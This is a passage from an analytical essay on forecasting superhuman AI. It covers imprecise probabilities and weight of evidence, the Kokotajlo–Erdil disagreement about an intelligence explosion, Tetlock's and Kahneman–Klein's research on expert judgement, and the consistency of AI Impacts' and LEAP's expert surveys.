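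Narayanan and Kapoor say they "largely agree" with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They object that the particular probabilities in dispute are unreliable and lack justification. The disagreement is therefore about how well supported a probability is, which can't be judged from the number alone.

### Weight of evidence

Alexander lists three events that should all get a probability of 50%: a fair coin landing heads, a coin landing heads when you suspect it is biased but don't know which way, and an unknown process producing "heads" when somebody has arbitrarily labelled its outcomes "heads" and "tails". He thinks this is fine because the 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much information it is based on can ask.

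The difference shows up when new evidence arrives. After ten heads in a row, someone certain that the coin is fair should still give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, while someone who began by thinking every degree of bias equally likely should give it an 11/12 chance, or about 92%.

A probability alone leaves out what the economist John Maynard Keynes called weight, which Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, describes as the quantity of relevant evidence in an argument's premises. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Two people might both give superhuman AI a 30% chance by 2031, one after ten years of research and the other after listening to a podcast. A surprising new test result should usually change the podcast listener's estimate much more.

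Keynes held that some probabilities have no numerical value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. The encyclopedia's *Imprecise Probabilities* entry quotes an earlier objection from the logician George Boole, who in 1854 called it "unphilosophical" to suppose that an expectation, considered as an emotion, could have a numerical measure.

Imprecise probabilities offer a middle position, in which a person holds a set of probabilities instead of one, and the set is wide when the evidence is thin. The philosopher James Joyce defended this in 2005 as a way to make beliefs reflect only the evidence. When new evidence arrives, each probability in the set is updated by Bayes' rule. Suppose you give superhuman AI by 2031 a chance of between 10% and 50%, and then learn something four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Your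 range becomes 31% to 80%, which is higher but no narrower. If more evidence brought the combined likelihood ratio to 36, the range would be 80% to 97%, and your starting point would matter much less.

A range still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose its ends. If someone avoids choosing by starting with everything from 0 to 100%, no evidence will ever narrow the range, because some of the starting numbers are so close to zero that they stay there however strong the evidence is. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* attributes this objection to the philosophers Roger White and Aron Vallinder, who argue that people reasoning this way get stuck in ambivalence. A sceptic who says that absolutely anything could be true of AI timelines has the same problem, and has to rule something out before she can learn from new results.

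The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has for years rated likelihood and confidence on separate scales. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means at least 66% and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. A panel on AI might similarly write that superhuman AI by 2031 is about as likely as not, with low confidence. Readers would then know that the forecast could change a lot within a year.

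The comparison also helps the sceptics, because the IPCC generally gives likelihoods only for findings in which it has high confidence. A panel that did the same might decline to give a likelihood for superhuman AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a similar scheme by Friedman and Zeckhauser, who separate a probability from the confidence it deserves. They think forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on two of the scheme's three tests, a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion. Forecasts that superhuman AI will arrive soon have a better basis in evidence, but the range of reasonable opinion about them is not obviously narrower.

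### Over 50% or about 20%?

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) published a conversation in late November between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel's summary gives Erdil's estimate as about 20%, but in the conversation Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

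The two percentages are best understood as each man's confidence in one mechanism, since neither got his figure by counting cases. Erdil traced the disagreement to this mechanism, the "software-only singularity", in which better AI systems make better use of a fixed supply of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of data to improve AI further, and this repeats long enough to produce about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the available evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in it. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal.

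Erdil infers a low probability from thin evidence for an explosion, which is reasonable if explosions seem unlikely by default. But someone who sees an explosion as the natural continuation of what is already happening at AI companies would be justified in giving a high probability if the evidence against it were thin. With so little evidence, the probability depends mostly on which default a forecaster chooses, and choosing one is the reference class problem again.

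Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds. One piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise Erdil's 20% to 50%, the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. According to Patel, both thought that the gap wasn't huge and that, on either figure, the world needs to grapple with how AI might transform it and have a sensible plan.

A little arithmetic shows why they could agree on that. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the explosion happened. It is worth buying when

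probability of the explosion > C / L

Both men should take a precaution that costs 5% of the loss, but only Kokotajlo should take one that costs 30%. This may partly explain why they agreed about preparing and disagreed about pausing. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, whereas Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI unless somebody slows the companies down substantially. But they also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, which changes the size of the loss. And their agreement gives no reason to prepare to someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, since she could reject even the 5% precaution.

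### Is it evidence, and may a government act on it?

A forecast can be evidence even if a government shouldn't act on it, and most of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about government action. They don't object to academics forecasting AI risk, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. An investor who trusts Kokotajlo loses her own money if he is wrong, whereas a government that restricts the release of open AI models burdens people who never agreed with the forecast. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials need reasons they can explain to the public. Courts similarly exclude hearsay even when it may well be true.

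This is a good argument against using a table of medians to justify a ban, but a weaker reason for confidence in the alternative. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader commented on the essay to ask how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. They answer in a note to the essay that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it has no bearing on the size of the risk and gives little guidance on choices that restrict nobody, such as how much public money to spend on testing AI.

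Another reader beneath the essay raised a problem about cause and effect. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, and a forecast that allowed for this would give a lower chance of extinction. The lower figure would not mean that work on deflection was unnecessary. A government needs to know what would happen with and without a policy, and a single probability of disaster combines the two. The AI Futures Project's arrival dates are more useful here because they assume no deliberate slowdown, so they describe what the group expects if governments leave the companies alone.

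Some policies make sense across a wide range of probabilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises one proposal in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (2026). The research organisation RAND advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. Its suggestions include better information on who has how much computing power, technology for verifying international agreements, and emergency plans. An official could defend most of these to voters without claiming to know whether the probability of near-term superhuman AI is 5% or 50%.

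Slowing AI development is harder to defend that way, because it requires a large sacrifice, and whether that sacrifice is justified depends on the probability. Waiting for better evidence would be right for most policies, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. If Kokotajlo's dates are right, governments can wait perhaps a year.

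## What does research on expert judgement lead us to expect?

Nobody can score a forecast of superhuman AI yet, but psychologists have tested experts in many other fields. Some experts were very good and others barely beat chance, and much of the difference came from the kind of task. Forecasting superhuman AI resembles the harder tasks in most but not all ways.

### When does intuition deserve trust?

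Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition worked, such as firefighting commanders. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but found that they mostly agreed. They treat intuition as recognition, in which a clue in the situation matches something in the expert's memory and brings the answer to mind. Such intuition is reliable only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid clues and the expert has practised in it long enough, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

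Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who asked them about particular cases found real clues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock pickers lack such clues, because if public information showed that a share was cheap, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting was about as hopeless as picking stocks.

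An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether her intuition is good, because people can feel just as sure of a bad one. Their confidence often depends on how neatly the information fits together, even when it is flimsy. A researcher who is certain that superhuman AI is two years away may be right, but her certainty adds little evidence that she is.

AI development has regularities. METR's measurements show some abilities growing exponentially, and someone who has watched several generations of models may have a good feel for what the next one will do. The dispute is over whether those regularities continue all the way to superhuman AI. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding had unexpected damage. The firefighters' experience came from other buildings, and forecasters' experience with earlier models may likewise not carry over to superhuman AI.

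Lack of practice is a bigger problem. Chess masters learn from thousands of games, but nobody has forecast superhuman AI and then seen it arrive. A forecast for 2027 can soon be checked, which helps us judge the forecaster but gives her little practice. Feedback on smaller milestones comes faster, but it can mislead. A forecaster who has correctly predicted several steep rises in test scores may come to trust her sense of how close superhuman AI is, even though she has only practised predicting test scores.

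Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, but forecasters can also reason step by step from data, which lets other people check the steps. Even a careful argument usually contains a few numbers that somebody chose by feel, such as the AI Futures Project's estimate of how fast research taste improves, and the conditions apply to those numbers.

### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known test of expert forecasts is Philip Tetlock's study of political judgement, which ran for almost 20 years and became the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Participants rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, according to the blogger Jason Collins's notes on the book. According to Dan Gardner and Tetlock's lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011),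 some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. On average they did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, and statistical models outperformed all of them.

The averages hid a difference between two styles of thinking. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs, after an old saying that the hedgehog knows one big thing. They applied a favourite theory everywhere, often called outcomes certain or impossible, and did worse than random guessing. The other group, which he called foxes, drew on many sources, doubted themselves more, and sometimes beat the simple rule. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the foxes' advantage held for both calibration and discrimination. Credentials and access to classified information made almost no difference.

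Tetlock's result is a good reason to check what simple extrapolation predicts before listening to an expert. For AI, though, the reference class problem also affects the "more of the same" rule, because we could extrapolate from either the many years without superhuman AI or the recent growth in AI's abilities.

The next big test was a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions. Most questions were about world events between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Research on short-range forecasts like these suggests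 that training improves accuracy by about 8–12%, and selecting superforecasters improves it by 25–40%.

These tournaments are strong evidence that forecasting involves some skill, and they show that careful people can improve at it without being specialists in the subject. But most of the questions had answers within a year, and many had obvious precedents.

### Forecasts over decades

Evidence about longer-range forecasts is scarce. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a report by the foundation Open Philanthropy, found that many old forecasts are too vague to score. Others are precise, but the information needed to check them is missing or unreliable.

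Tetlock collected long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that he could score by 2022 (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers counted people as experts on a topic if it was central to their professional work, and compared them with highly educated people from other specialities.

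| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Experts | Non-experts | Always stating the true overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

The nuclear experts forecast clearly better than the non-experts. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were right 77% of the time, compared with 55% for non-experts. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) also reports that the experts' forecasts were the better guide whatever probability a decision-maker required before acting. For border changes, the small difference between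 experts and non-experts could easily be chance, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast as it did for nuclear forecasts as the forecasts looked further ahead.

Tetlock and colleagues reject the popular claim that the 2005 study showed experts to be no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and they point out that it had no data on forecasts beyond five years. Kahneman and Klein therefore went beyond the evidence when they cited it in calling long-term political forecasting impossible. Tetlock's group also acknowledges that its own evidence is limited, because the samples were tiny, participants spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers deliberately picked slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance of success.

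The nuclear experts may have done well because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while no comparable science explains why borders move. Superhuman AI also depends on engineering, and outsiders can track some of the inputs, such as chips and data centres. But the nuclear experts were judging which countries would repeat what others had already done. The AI equivalent is predicting when a second company will match the first, and experts may well be good at that. Predicting the first superhuman AI is more like predicting the first atomic bomb before anyone knew how to build one.

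The study also suggests a check that a reader can make without waiting for any outcome. If an event has the same chance p of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

so 10% over five years becomes 41% over 25. Most forecasters raised their numbers too little as the period lengthened, and the nuclear experts came closest to the formula. Suppose someone gives superhuman AI a 20% chance by the end of 2031 and 25% by the end of 2051. If it hasn't arrived by 2031, she is giving it only about a 6% chance (5/80) over the next 20 years. She may have a good reason, such as an expected end to the rapid growth in computing power, but she ought to be able to state it.

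Good scores can also hide a serious mistake. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and the non-experts gave it 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better, but a single war in that decade would have reversed the ranking. Similarly, someone who predicts every year that superhuman AI won't arrive will score very well until the year it arrives.

### Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

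Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The resulting dates were often 50 years apart. Of the 62 predictions that the researchers classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

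A date about 20 years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to make her work seem important, but far enough away that she may have retired before anyone can show she was wrong. The data did not support another theory, that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

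Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and laypeople was based on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the dataset had no column for expertise. They had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

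Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Half of everyone else's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. These differences don't show which group was more accurate. The AGI researchers might have known more, or people who expected AGI soon might have been more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds the two explanations hard to separate.

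The dates are so widely spread that most of the individual predictions have to be wrong, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that the distribution as a whole could still be informative. The clustering is more worrying, because it suggests that many forecasters weren't responding to evidence. The HLMI date of 2047 from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was 24 years ahead, which fits the old pattern. The AI Futures Project's dates don't fit it, and Metaculus users have moved their date much closer. Those forecasters have clearly responded to something, but short forecasts have failed before. For example, Armstrong and Sotala cite a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade.

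Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs new insights. People are fairly good at predicting grind but can rarely predict when an insight will come. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. If AI itself can produce the ideas that AI research needs, companies could get more insights by spending more on computing power, and progress might become easier to forecast. Much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil is about whether AI can do this.

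### Testing the experts first

Roger Cooke's method deals with unreliable experts by testing them (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). Each expert answers the questions of interest along with about ten test questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For every quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value.

If her ranges are honest and accurate, about one correct answer in ten should fall outside them. Her accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss at least as many as she did. With ten questions, that is 7% if she misses three and 1% if she misses four. The organisers multiply this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, and use the result to weight her answers to the real questions. Accuracy scores vary far more than narrowness scores, so she can't make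 up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. An expert whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff gets no weight.

In one study, nine specialists estimated how much invasive species had cost the Great Lakes of North America. Their accuracy scores on test questions ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and the organisers gave weight to only two specialists. The weighted combination scored 0.93 on the test questions, while a simple average of all nine scored 0.04. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of weighting, because the organisers chose the weights using the same questions. The two approaches gave similar middle estimates for the damage, but the simple average gave ranges about a third wider.

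Across 33 studies, only 87 of 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, although all were established in their fields. Asking colleagues whom to trust doesn't help identify the accurate ones, because experts give higher ratings to colleagues with more experience and publications, and neither predicts who will do well.

A similar exam for AI forecasters would need questions close to the subject. General-knowledge questions wouldn't work, because experts do no better on them than other people, and scores on them don't predict how experts perform in their own field. The organisers could ask what time horizon METR will measure for the best public model in six months, or how much it will cost next year to match today's top score on a particular benchmark. They could also use results that exist but aren't public, such as a company's trial of how much a new model speeds up its engineers. The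 exam should include areas where progress has been slow, since otherwise anyone who expects fast progress everywhere would pass.

The hard part would be persuading people that the exam measures the right skill. Colson and Cooke warn that critics will reject the weights if they doubt that the test questions are a fair guide to the real ones. Someone could predict time horizons perfectly for a year and still have no idea whether an AI that becomes good at coding will also develop good scientific judgement. Colson and Cooke think expert judgement is best suited to questions such as how toxic a new chemical is to humans, where researchers can't run the experiment but have related measurements from animals. Their example of an unsuitable subject is the behaviour of a god. Superhuman AI is somewhere in between, and when it arrives also depends on choices by companies and governments, which may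 be beyond anyone's expertise to predict.

### Building AI and forecasting it

Kahneman and Klein found that professionals are often skilled at one part of their work and poor at another, which they call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced. Both may fail to realise where their skill stops, because the good feedback they get on one task makes them confident about the other.

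An engineer who trains AI models often learns quickly whether a change has worked. Over the years, this feedback can give her excellent intuition about which experiments to run, and probably some about what the next model will be able to do. But it gives her no practice at estimating how long a series of unsolved problems will take, or how much a chip shortage or a new law would delay the result. A superforecaster has practised making such estimates but may misunderstand the technical evidence.

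The nuclear experts show that knowledge of a subject can improve long-range forecasts, so we shouldn't ignore the people who build AI. They are most useful on questions close to their daily work, such as whether more training is likely to fix a known weakness or a new idea is needed. Turning their answers into a date for superhuman AI is a separate job that should go to someone who has shown skill at forecasting.

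## What do surveys of AI researchers say, and how consistent are the answers?

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, asking AI researchers to forecast their own field. Grace and colleagues consider researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess about AI, though not skilled forecasters. Until we know whether the forecasts were right, we can test their consistency by comparing the answers that similar researchers give to differently worded questions.

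### How the survey works

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had published at two leading AI conferences to take its survey. In 2023 it added four more conferences and journals and invited everyone whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. About 15% (2,778) took part. The latest round, in 2024, was smaller, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026, summing them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The forecast dates that people usually quote come from the 2023 survey.

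AI Impacts' 2023 survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI risk would not be more inclined than others to open it. AI Impacts also paid respondents, and it tested the questions by having people explain aloud how they understood each one.

Each respondent saw only a random subset of the questions, so 1,714 people forecast HLMI, 774 forecast FAOL, and each of 39 narrower tasks got about 250 estimates. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. She was responding to critics who had concluded from the smaller numbers that many respondents skipped questions.

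Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. The other half received three numbers of years and gave a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves.

Respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the next survey, 14 months later, the date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched between those two surveys. The FAOL date moved from 2164 to 2116 over the same 14 months.

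The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, rising to 60% after 30 years. These answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, even though the expected date of HLMI changed. Researchers may have a settled view of what follows HLMI, or many may have chosen a familiar round number for a question they had barely considered.

### Similar questions, different dates

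High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers all tasks, should also bring full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers all occupations, or very nearly, because occupations consist of tasks. But the people who forecast HLMI gave it a 50% chance by 2047, while the people who forecast FAOL didn't give it even a 20% chance until 2051. If HLMI implies FAOL, nobody could consistently believe both forecasts. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years between the 50% dates in all three survey rounds from 2016 to 2023, so the gap isn't peculiar to one sample.

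Different people answered the two questions, so this gap could arise without anyone contradicting themselves. But the organisers assigned people to the two groups at random, so each group would probably have answered much as the other did if they had swapped questions.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Before forecasting FAOL, people forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just imagined replacing a surgeon may well give a later date. Only the HLMI group had instructions to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People also may not have thought about physical work until they read the word "occupation", or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

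Which date to trust depends on why the two differ. If picturing real jobs made people notice obstacles, 2116 is the more carefully considered forecast, but if they were thinking about when employers would replace their staff, it is a forecast of something they weren't asked about.

The choice between asking for a year and asking for a probability also made a large difference. For HLMI, people who supplied years gave a combined 50% date 17 years away, and people who supplied probabilities gave one 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the 2023 answers as people had typed them, before any curve-fitting. These are the medians:

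| What people had to supply | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

When asked how long it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 50% likely, the typical researcher said 20 years, but when asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years, the typical answer was 30%. Grace and colleagues don't know which format gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally.

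The ten-year forecasts are the most relevant to near-term AI. The median forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while at least half of those asked about full automation of labour (FAOL) gave it a 0% chance. Respondents also disagreed widely when answering the same question in the same format. At least 15% gave HLMI a 0% chance within ten years, and at least 15% gave it 50% or more. Yet when the organisers asked a sample of respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

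The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 round "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, is less critical. It lists sensitivity to wording as one of several well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, but also notes the benefit of hearing from people with direct knowledge of the technology.

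### Which date is the headline?

The answers vary so much that the analyst's choices can move the result by decades. Adamczewski made two important changes to Grace and colleagues' analysis. He combined the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considered them two wordings of one question, and he took the median probability for each year instead of the mean.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
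|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues' own figure for a 50% chance of FAOL is 2116; Adamczewski's table has 2110.)

The mean and the median differ because a few high estimates can pull up the mean. Suppose five researchers give an event chances of 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The mean is 23% and the median is 5%. In the early years of a forecast, most respondents give low probabilities and a minority give high ones, so the mean gives a higher chance of early arrival than the median does. Anyone who quotes this survey in support of near-term AI is relying heavily on that minority. They might understand the technology best or they might be overconfident, and the survey can't show which.

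Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low" and his confidence in combining the two questions as moderate. He also tried the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight, but it didn't work because so many people had given probabilities at or near 0% or 100%. He found that the curves Grace and colleagues had fitted sometimes badly misrepresented individuals' answers. For example, one person gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to that person's answers put it at 99.98%. Replacing the curves with better ones barely changed the combined result.

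Adamczewski is most confident that a summary should show how much people disagree. On his combined figures, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere between 1% and 60%. A headline date hides this range, and works that cite the survey tend to report the HLMI date rather than the FAOL one. Of the 20 academic works he looked at that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both. AI Impacts, which organised the survey, also gave the HLMI date as the main result in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and admitted that leaving out FAOL biased it.

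Grace accepts that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. But she argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology is already a bet on what will happen. She would rather base that bet on the stated guesses of many informed people than on the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She recommends responding to the results with more careful analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers. This is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the forecasts of 2047 and 2116.

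### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to get more considered forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The experts answer monthly surveys, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and explained their forecasts in writing. On many questions they give a range as well as a central estimate, so each person's uncertainty can be separated from disagreement between people.

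Experts still disagreed after more time and more explanation. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in the forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from differences between experts. A quarter of the experts predicted that drugs discovered with AI would account for more than half of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter predicted less than 10%.

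The panel's latest AGI forecasts come from a survey in April and May 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and expected it in 2047.

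"AGI by 2050" is an easy way to misquote this result, because the date assumes that AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance, multiply by 80%:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it comes from multiplying medians from separate questions, but it shows that the median expert thought AGI was unlikely by the end of 2031.

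The LEAP result is also odd when compared with the 2023 survey. Unlike HLMI, LEAP's AGI leaves out physical work and may cost five times as much as a person, so it should arrive sooner. But the LEAP experts, who had seen more than two further years of AI progress, gave a later date for a 50% chance of AGI than the 2047 researchers had given for HLMI. This may be partly because LEAP reports medians and because the panel might take time to agree that AGI had arrived. The two groups of experts were also different, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the wording.

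Dates around 2050 have appeared before. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that its respondents' median estimate for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was around 2040 to 2050. The similarity doesn't establish a stable consensus, because the definitions differed and AI changed enormously in the meantime. Some people may think of the middle of the century when they mean "in my lifetime, but not soon".

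Another LEAP result can be used to check whether the experts' answers were consistent. In April 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, more than double in just over eight months. At that pace, models would reach eight hours in about September 2027, but the same panel's median date for eight hours was 2030. The superforecasters' answers of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028 are much more consistent. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, although anyone who expected that should have been able to give a reason. Alternatively, many may have answered the two questions without comparing them. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at just over three hours, already close to the experts' forecast for the end of the year.

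The institute has also begun to repeat questions, so it can watch the same people change their minds. The first question it repeated was about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a level 7 "technology of the decade", electricity is a level 8 "technology of the century" and agriculture is level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average forecast of people who answered both times changed as follows:

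| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, and the two groups ended close together. Most people (74%) stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. These forecasts concern AI's effect on society, which depends on adoption as well as ability, so they don't show how much anyone changed their expected date for AGI.

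### A survey without dates

Some researchers think asking AI scientists for forecasts is the wrong way to learn from them. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to treating respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI as having privileged knowledge of the future, and argue that predictions hide the variety of opinion in the field. They emailed nearly 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about three-quarters of them from people working mainly with AI. They published the results in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, so their data is no more recent than AI Impacts' latest round.

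O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask for dates. Their closest question was whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. They did not define AGI, so two people who agreed may have had very different systems in mind. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 can both call it inevitable. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether superhuman AI is near, though it does show that a confident forecast of AGI would not represent the views of the whole field.

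They also report an earlier survey of 475 members of a major AI association, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result bears more directly on timing, because many forecasts that AGI will arrive soon assume that existing methods will keep improving. But AGI could still arrive soon if companies find new methods.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the same team, says the survey is valuable for what it reveals about researchers' present worries, not for prediction. That is a fair description, and it would be a mistake to treat the survey as a rival to AI Impacts' forecast merely because more people answered it.

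### Worthless or merely noisy?

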